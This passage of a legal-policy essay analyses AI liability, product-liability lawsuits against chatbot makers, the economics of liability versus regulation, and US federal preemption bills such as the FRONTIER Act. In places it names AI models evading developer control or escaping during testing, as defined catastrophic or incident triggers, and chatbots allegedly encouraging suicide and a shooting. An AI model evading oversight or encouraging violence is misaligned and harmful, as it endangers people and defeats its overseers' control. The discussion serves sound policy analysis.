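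More lawsuits followed, and in February 2026 a California judge issued a coordination order for a group of suits against OpenAI (Murphy, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The title does not establish that ChatGPT is a product, and the National Law Review points out that OpenAI's filings characterize it differently. At about that time, Mondaq noted that the court in one of the cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation. In May, Google argued in another suicide case that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

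Courts have disagreed about other software too:

| Case | Software | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (Florida, 2022) | ride-hailing app | a product, because the claim concerned the app's design |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California, 2023) | Facebook | more like a service |
| Federal social media cases (2023) | Facebook, YouTube and others | some features can be products, without a ruling on whole platforms |
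| *Neville v. Snap* (California) | Snapchat | "product or service" is a false choice, so the claim could continue |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California) | several social media platforms | not products |

*K.G.M.* is the most useful case for understanding triggers because the plaintiff lost under product liability, which covers only a certain type of thing, but won on the same facts under negligence, which depends on foreseeable injury. The court threw out the product claims, comparing them to "a four-dimensional peg" that would not fit a three-dimensional hole. It thought the flexible principles of negligence were better suited to the technology. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users.

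Defamation law doesn't require a product either. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot had allegedly made, and called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026).

Legislatures can also settle by statute whether software is a product. A 2024 European directive defines software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In the United States, the answer still depends on the state and sometimes on the judge, so developers can foresee that they may be sued but often can't predict which rules would apply.

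### When lawsuits work better than regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. A regulator can order a precaution before anyone is hurt. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes but lets it choose its own precautions. Shavell compared the two by asking who knows more about the risks, how much each system costs to administer, whether a company could pay for the harm it caused, and whether it might escape being sued.

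Developers tend to know more than officials about how their models behave and what a safeguard would cost, which usually favors liability over regulation. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to use that knowledge, while a regulator without it might order an expensive safeguard that achieves nothing. In some cases the government may know more, for example about what a terrorist group still needs to build a weapon.

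Liability also costs less to administer, because courts only deal with cases in which somebody was hurt. Suppose 200 new models appear each year and the required test costs $1 million per model. Testing them all costs $200 million a year, even if every model is harmless. If one of the 200 injures someone and the lawsuit costs $5 million, liability costs $5 million a year, apart from compensation.

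The other two considerations favor regulation, and both become more serious as the possible harm grows.

### A disaster larger than the company

Suppose a firm's model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, is

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

A $5 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, preventing $10 million in expected harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, the firm would be negligent if it skipped the precaution.

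But the firm has only $100 million in assets. If the disaster happens, the victims can take all of that and no more, so the firm's expected liability is

0.01 × $100 million = $1 million.

If the firm cares only about money, it will not spend $5 million to avoid an expected cost of $1 million. The law sets the right duty for the firm, and a court would rule against the firm afterwards, but the threat of that ruling is too small to change the firm's decision. Limited liability usually protects the shareholders' other wealth.

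In this example, a firm would need at least $500 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Liability therefore works worst on small companies, while the American frontier laws place their heaviest duties on large ones. A small firm with a dangerous model may escape both. Large developers can pay for a $1 billion disaster, as Meta's $18 billion settlement over teenagers suggests, but liability works poorly on them too if the harm could reach trillions.

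Escape from suit can weaken the incentive just as much. Take a company that could pay the full $1 billion but has only one chance in ten of losing in court after the disaster. Its expected liability is

0.01 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $1 million,

and it too will decline the precaution.

### When there is nobody to sue, or nobody yet

Shavell observed that companies often avoid being sued when harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source. A catastrophe involving AI could have any of these features. If an attacker planned a biological attack with the help of three chatbots and a library, the victims' families would have to prove that one particular model's help made a difference. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model, there might be no record of the conversation.

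The developer could also argue that it could not have foreseen the attacker's crime, or that the crime was the real cause of the harm. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a single gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

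A model may also cause harm before it is sold. Strict liability generally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed, so it might not cover a model that escapes during testing. Negligence law could cover it, but damages cannot bring back the dead, and if a disaster killed most people, no working court would be left to award them.

Suing before any harm occurs is difficult. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether a lawsuit could prevent the kind of disaster that AI executives themselves warn of, and its headline reports that lawyers are cautious. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided a case against a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. It held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages in federal court, because the bureau had not sent their reports to anyone and a risk of harm alone was not enough. A court can sometimes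 forbid conduct that threatens imminent harm, but a suit based on a 1 percent chance of disaster at an unknown date would be hard to bring.

This is the best argument for triggers that operate before anyone is affected. A compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can cross it before anyone is harmed. A rule that applies only once there is an identifiable victim can prevent harm only if the company fears a lawsuit, and it has less to fear when the disaster would be too large to pay for or too hard to trace.

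### Insurance and punitive damages

Defenders of liability have replies to each of these problems. The usual answer to inability to pay is compulsory insurance. If the firm with $100 million must insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium is $10 million without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the firm will spend $5 million on the precaution to save about $10 million in premiums. If insurance were voluntary, the firm would have little reason to buy it, since most of the payout would go to victims it could not have paid anyway.

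The scheme works only if the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge $10 million either way, and the firm saves nothing by being careful. An insurer would therefore have to inspect developers and test their models, much as a regulator does. A law requiring insurance also needs its own trigger, such as compute or revenue, because it has to determine who must buy insurance before any harm occurs.

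American nuclear power combines these methods. Reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion. Congress capped the operators' liability at about that amount, and they still need a license to operate.

Punitive damages could make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm, and the same carelessness could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should add the cost of that risk to the award.

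To see how this might work, suppose that skipping the $5 million precaution also creates a 10 percent chance of a minor accident that does $2 million in damage. That adds $200,000 to the firm's expected liability, which is now $1.2 million. The firm is still ignoring $9 million of the expected harm from the disaster. If courts added $90 million in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happened, the firm's expected liability would rise by

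0.1 × $90 million = $9 million,

to $10.2 million. It would then buy the precaution, and it could just afford the $92 million award if it had to pay it.

However, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and $90 million is 45 times the $2 million in damage. At nine times, the punitive award would be $18 million and the firm's expected liability only $3 million, so the firm would again decline the precaution. The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. And the method depends on small accidents coming first, because if a catastrophe gives no warning, there is no earlier case in which to make the award.

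Legislatures can make it harder to escape a lawsuit by changing what victims have to prove. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is otherwise likely. These changes would help victims more when the chatbot that harmed them has been identified.

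Shavell thought society could use both regulation and liability. Regulation can require a basic level of care, and liability can give companies a reason to do more when they know of dangers the regulator missed. The replies justify keeping liability for large developers and traceable harms, but liability is no substitute for acting before harm occurs.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In a lawsuit, an injury both makes a company answerable and shows what it should have prevented. The American frontier laws separate those roles. They assign duties to developers based on training compute, and define the risk those developers must manage by predicted deaths and damage. Harm to people is still central to these laws, but the duties apply even if nobody has been harmed.

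The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how the definition works. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

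- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The bill does not cover information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful federal activity, or harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

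| Text | Size of the harm | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | yes |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | largely the same | no |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | the same | yes |
| EU AI Act | no fixed number | no |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* spotted the missing phrase in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The phrase was back a few weeks later when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Some invented cases show what difference it makes:

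| Risk that a developer foresees | Is it catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|
| A model gives secret weapons knowledge to an attacker, who kills 80 people at once | yes |
| The same attack, but the attacker could have found the knowledge in a library | no |
| An unsupervised agent cheats 2 million people out of $600 each, or $1.2 billion in all | only if the whole campaign is one incident |
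| Conversations with a chatbot contribute to 80 separate suicides in a year | no |
| An agent's cyberattack does $300 million in damage | no |

The bill does not define "incident", so a developer could not be sure whether the fraud counted as one. Removing the phrase would settle that case. It probably would not extend the bill to the suicides, because they don't involve a weapon, one of the listed crimes or a loss of control.

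A reasonable case for the condition is that it leaves to liability many of the harms that liability handles best. When harm builds up one person at a time, the first victims can sue and the company can change its product before thousands more are hurt. The suits against OpenAI are an example of that process, although it is slow and comes too late for the first families. When a single attack kills 80 people, the company has no chance to change its product first.

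It also leaves out harms that are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If a model slightly misleads 10 million voters, none of them has an injury worth suing over, and no single incident kills anyone or destroys property. According to CSIS, the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage. That includes more of what people fear from AI, but without numerical thresholds, it is harder for developers to know in advance how serious a risk must be to trigger the rules.

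The definitions also affect what developers must report after something goes wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, losing control of a frontier model is a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, so officials would get a warning before there are victims. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The bill also brings negligence reasoning into regulation. Very large developers would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering both the probability and the size of each. A jury does similar weighing under Learned Hand's formula, but under the bill a licensed outside assessor would review the weighing before an accident. The assessor would have no injury to examine and would have to estimate the 1 percent and the $1 billion that the worked example assumed.

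## How recent bills divide the field between the two kinds of trigger

The FRONTIER Act would set up a federal system for judging catastrophic risk and stop states from adding certain duties of their own. Congress has argued since 2025 over how much federal law should displace, or preempt, state AI law. An early proposal would have suspended almost every state law aimed at AI. Later proposals have tended to give the federal government the rules about powerful models and leave states the rules about the people AI affects, so a rule's trigger can help decide which government may write it.

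### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI, including software that makes automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. The moratorium would have applied regardless of a law's trigger, so states could have enforced neither a compute threshold nor a chatbot rule for child users.

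Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, urged Congress to drop the moratorium. Senators negotiated a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws unless they unduly burdened AI, so companies could still have argued that a strict law was not exempt. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had helped negotiate that version, turned against it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

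President Trump returned to the subject in an executive order on December 11, 2025. An order cannot displace state statutes by itself, so he directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt them. The advisers were not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers, or states' own purchase and use of AI. This exemption applied only to the recommendation, so it did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

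### The June draft and the word "development"

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, drew a narrower boundary. No state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, remedies under state common law, and laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. The ban on state laws and the draft's system of independent audits would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

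This boundary depends on what a law requires, not on what triggers it. A state could require hospitals to keep records whenever they use a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the hospitals act after deployment. It probably could not require developers to train children's chatbots differently, even though that rule would protect a particular group.

The ban also protected developers of any model, while the federal duties that would replace the state laws applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish a summary of their training data. The draft would displace that law and require reports only from frontier developers, a change that Trahan's office presents as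 relief for startups and open-source developers.

The office also lists part of California's SB 942 among the laws the draft would displace. SB 942 makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Its trigger is the number of users, and the watermark appears in the output of a product people already use. If the sponsors consider even part of this law a regulation of development, the exemption for deployed products may be narrower than it looks.

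The draft defines "deploy" in two ways, which adds to the uncertainty. For most purposes, a company deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. For preemption, it only has to make the model "available for use". Taken literally, the second definition would let states regulate a model as soon as the developer's own engineers began using it for their work. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since they meant to replace California's SB 53, which covers internal use.

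### The July bill and its list of duties

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. In this version, the sponsors replaced the ban on regulating development with limits on a few subjects. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about frontier AI's catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for AI deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

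The summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations, so this boundary comes closer to dividing laws by trigger, though still imperfectly. Under the summary's wording, the bill might leave in place a state law that forbade releasing any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths, because such a law would not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. That law would restrict developers far more than a reporting duty does.

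The FRONTIER Act would strongly protect general state laws and state laws about minors, but such a law could still fail in court, because state law also gives way when it obstructs the purpose of a federal law. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) involved a federal standard that let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that the standard blocked a state lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability.

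The federal government could itself act on both sides of the boundary. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use" in an emergency. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, such an order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's output. It would therefore reach some distilled models that fall below the compute threshold, but only after the Secretary had acted against the original.

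### A law against models that produce sexual images of minors

Suppose a state requires developers to remove sexual images of minors from their training data and test each model before release to make sure it will not produce new ones. The law protects a particular group but does so by regulating development.

Under the June draft, the law would probably be unenforceable for three years. Training and pre-release testing both count as "development". The law applies only to AI developers, so it is not one of general applicability, and its duties end before deployment begins. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, concludes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would almost certainly also displace a real Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

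Trahan's office was more reassuring, listing laws on child sexual abuse material among the general laws that the draft would preserve. That is right about ordinary criminal laws against making or possessing such images, which apply whatever tool the offender used. But those laws mainly punish the person who made the image, while the developer may be able to prevent it from being made. The draft's own safety duties would not require developers to do this, because they concern catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and much smaller models can generate images.

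The state might try to save its law by rewriting it as a ban on offering the public any model that produces such images. This would help, because the draft protects laws on "distribution, offering, or use". But Bullock expects courts to look past the wording and ask whether a law works as a command about development. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). It treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate in that way.

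The same state ban on offering could be valid for an online service and displaced for an open-weight model. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can block requests and check each picture, so it can obey the ban without retraining the model. The developer of a downloadable model cannot rely on such filters, because users can remove them. Its only realistic way to comply may be to change the training, which makes the ban look more like a regulation of development.

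The answer is much clearer under the July bill. Its ban on new state duties covers catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it would not apply to a duty to keep a model from producing sexual images of minors. Even if it did, the exemption for laws protecting minors would preserve the law.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may make or possess sexual images of minors, with any tool | survives | survives |
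| No company may offer an online service that produces them | probably survives | survives |
| No company may release a downloadable model that produces them | doubtful | survives |
| Developers must clean their training data and test for such images before release | probably displaced | survives |
| Developers must test for fake sexual images of adults before release | probably displaced | probably survives |
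| Frontier developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk | displaced | displaced |

The fifth row shows that the change in July did not depend only on the exemption for minors. That exemption does not cover a state law about fake nudes of adults, but such a law would probably survive because it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

A harder case for the July bill would be a state law requiring frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing AI-assisted attacks on schools. It would protect minors but also require transparency about catastrophic risk. If the exemption covered every such law, a state could reenact much of SB 53 by framing it as protection for children. A court would probably look for a danger particular to minors, as there is with sexual images, before letting the exemption override the ban.

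### The Senate draft and the November proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on talks about a separate bill among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", a capability trigger without a numerical threshold.

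The negotiators had not published the bill's text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether "state AI laws" meant only a few statutes on frontier models or the chatbot laws as well. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still thought that any action in 2026 would most likely come through this bill.

Two House proposals appeared on November 19. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).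 Maloy, a Republican, says the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | nearly all laws aimed at AI | laws that help people adopt AI, and general laws |
| December 2025 order | none directly, but it seeks a federal law to preempt state AI laws | child safety, data centers, state purchasing and use |
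| June 2026 draft | laws on developing any model | general laws, and laws on deployment and use |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | general laws, rules on use, laws protecting minors, state purchasing and use |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | state AI laws, to an unpublished extent | not published |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | would let states go further | stronger state protections |

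With a federal floor, a state can add to federal duties even when both laws use the same trigger. California could keep its threshold of 10^26 operations and impose a stricter duty above it, and nobody would have to decide whether that duty concerned development, use or children. However, developers might have to follow several sets of rules.

### Who wants which boundary

The White House has pressed for a single national standard, and the federal government moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's first AI law. The White House would exempt child safety laws from that standard, which is consistent with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium lost support partly because of its effect on child safety laws.

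Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general would lose power over state laws but gain a role in enforcing the federal one. Those who opted in would receive audit and incident reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In cases over independent assessments, they would have to notify the US attorney general, and a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. An attorney general who thought the federal government too lenient could not enforce a state version of the same duty instead.

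AI companies have taken different sides. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI bills. Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard. Supporters of the July bill want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," as Representative Scott Peters puts it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

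So far, state frontier laws differ fairly little. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours can meet all three deadlines. State chatbot laws differ much more, even in what they count as a companion. The July bill would prevent frontier laws from diverging later, but it would leave most of the existing differences between chatbot laws in place.

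A better argument for federal control is that states lack the staff and expertise to run a technical program. Bullock points out that under Illinois SB 315, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law does not expressly let the state write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. This argument is stronger for compute thresholds and capability tests, which need regular technical updates, than for deceptive advertising or chatbots for children, where states already enforce their own laws.

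Safety groups mostly objected to how much state law the June draft would displace. Bullock called its federal framework the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, largely because it would block laws that states might otherwise pass in the next three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

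The narrower July bill won over several critics. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". But in the same collection, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI, asks Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The bill gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, so immediate preemption might leave no working system for half a year or more. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

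### What a label is worth

These boundaries give developers and states a reason to dispute whether a law regulates development or use. If a state forbade chatbots from expressing romantic interest in minors, a developer would want to call that a development law, since the surest way to change a chatbot's manner is to fine-tune the model. The June draft would then displace the law. The state would call it a law on use, since the harm happens in conversations after release. Bullock thinks the draft might displace Idaho's chatbot law for the reason the developer would give, even though that law is addressed to operators.

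Laws classed as use laws tend to put duties on the businesses that use AI. That suits a developer better than it suits a lender that ranks loan applicants with the developer's model. Under the June draft, a state could have required the lender to explain its decision but probably could not have required the developer to train a fairer model. Bullock includes Colorado's 2026 law among those the draft would almost certainly displace. That seems too broad, since lenders would carry out many of the law's duties after deployment, but the duties it puts on developers would be at risk.

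Calling a law a development law helps frontier developers by giving them one regulator, and it helps safety groups if that regulator is competent and well funded. Under the June draft, smaller developers would have benefited most, because they would have escaped state rules on development without taking on the federal duties of a frontier developer.

Labeling a law as child safety gives a state the most protection from preemption, because that label appears in both the December order and the July bill. The label also gives legislators a reason to put broader rules into children's bills. If chatbot operators comply with California's SB 1119 by treating every user as a child, a law that survives preemption because it protects minors will also change the product for adults.
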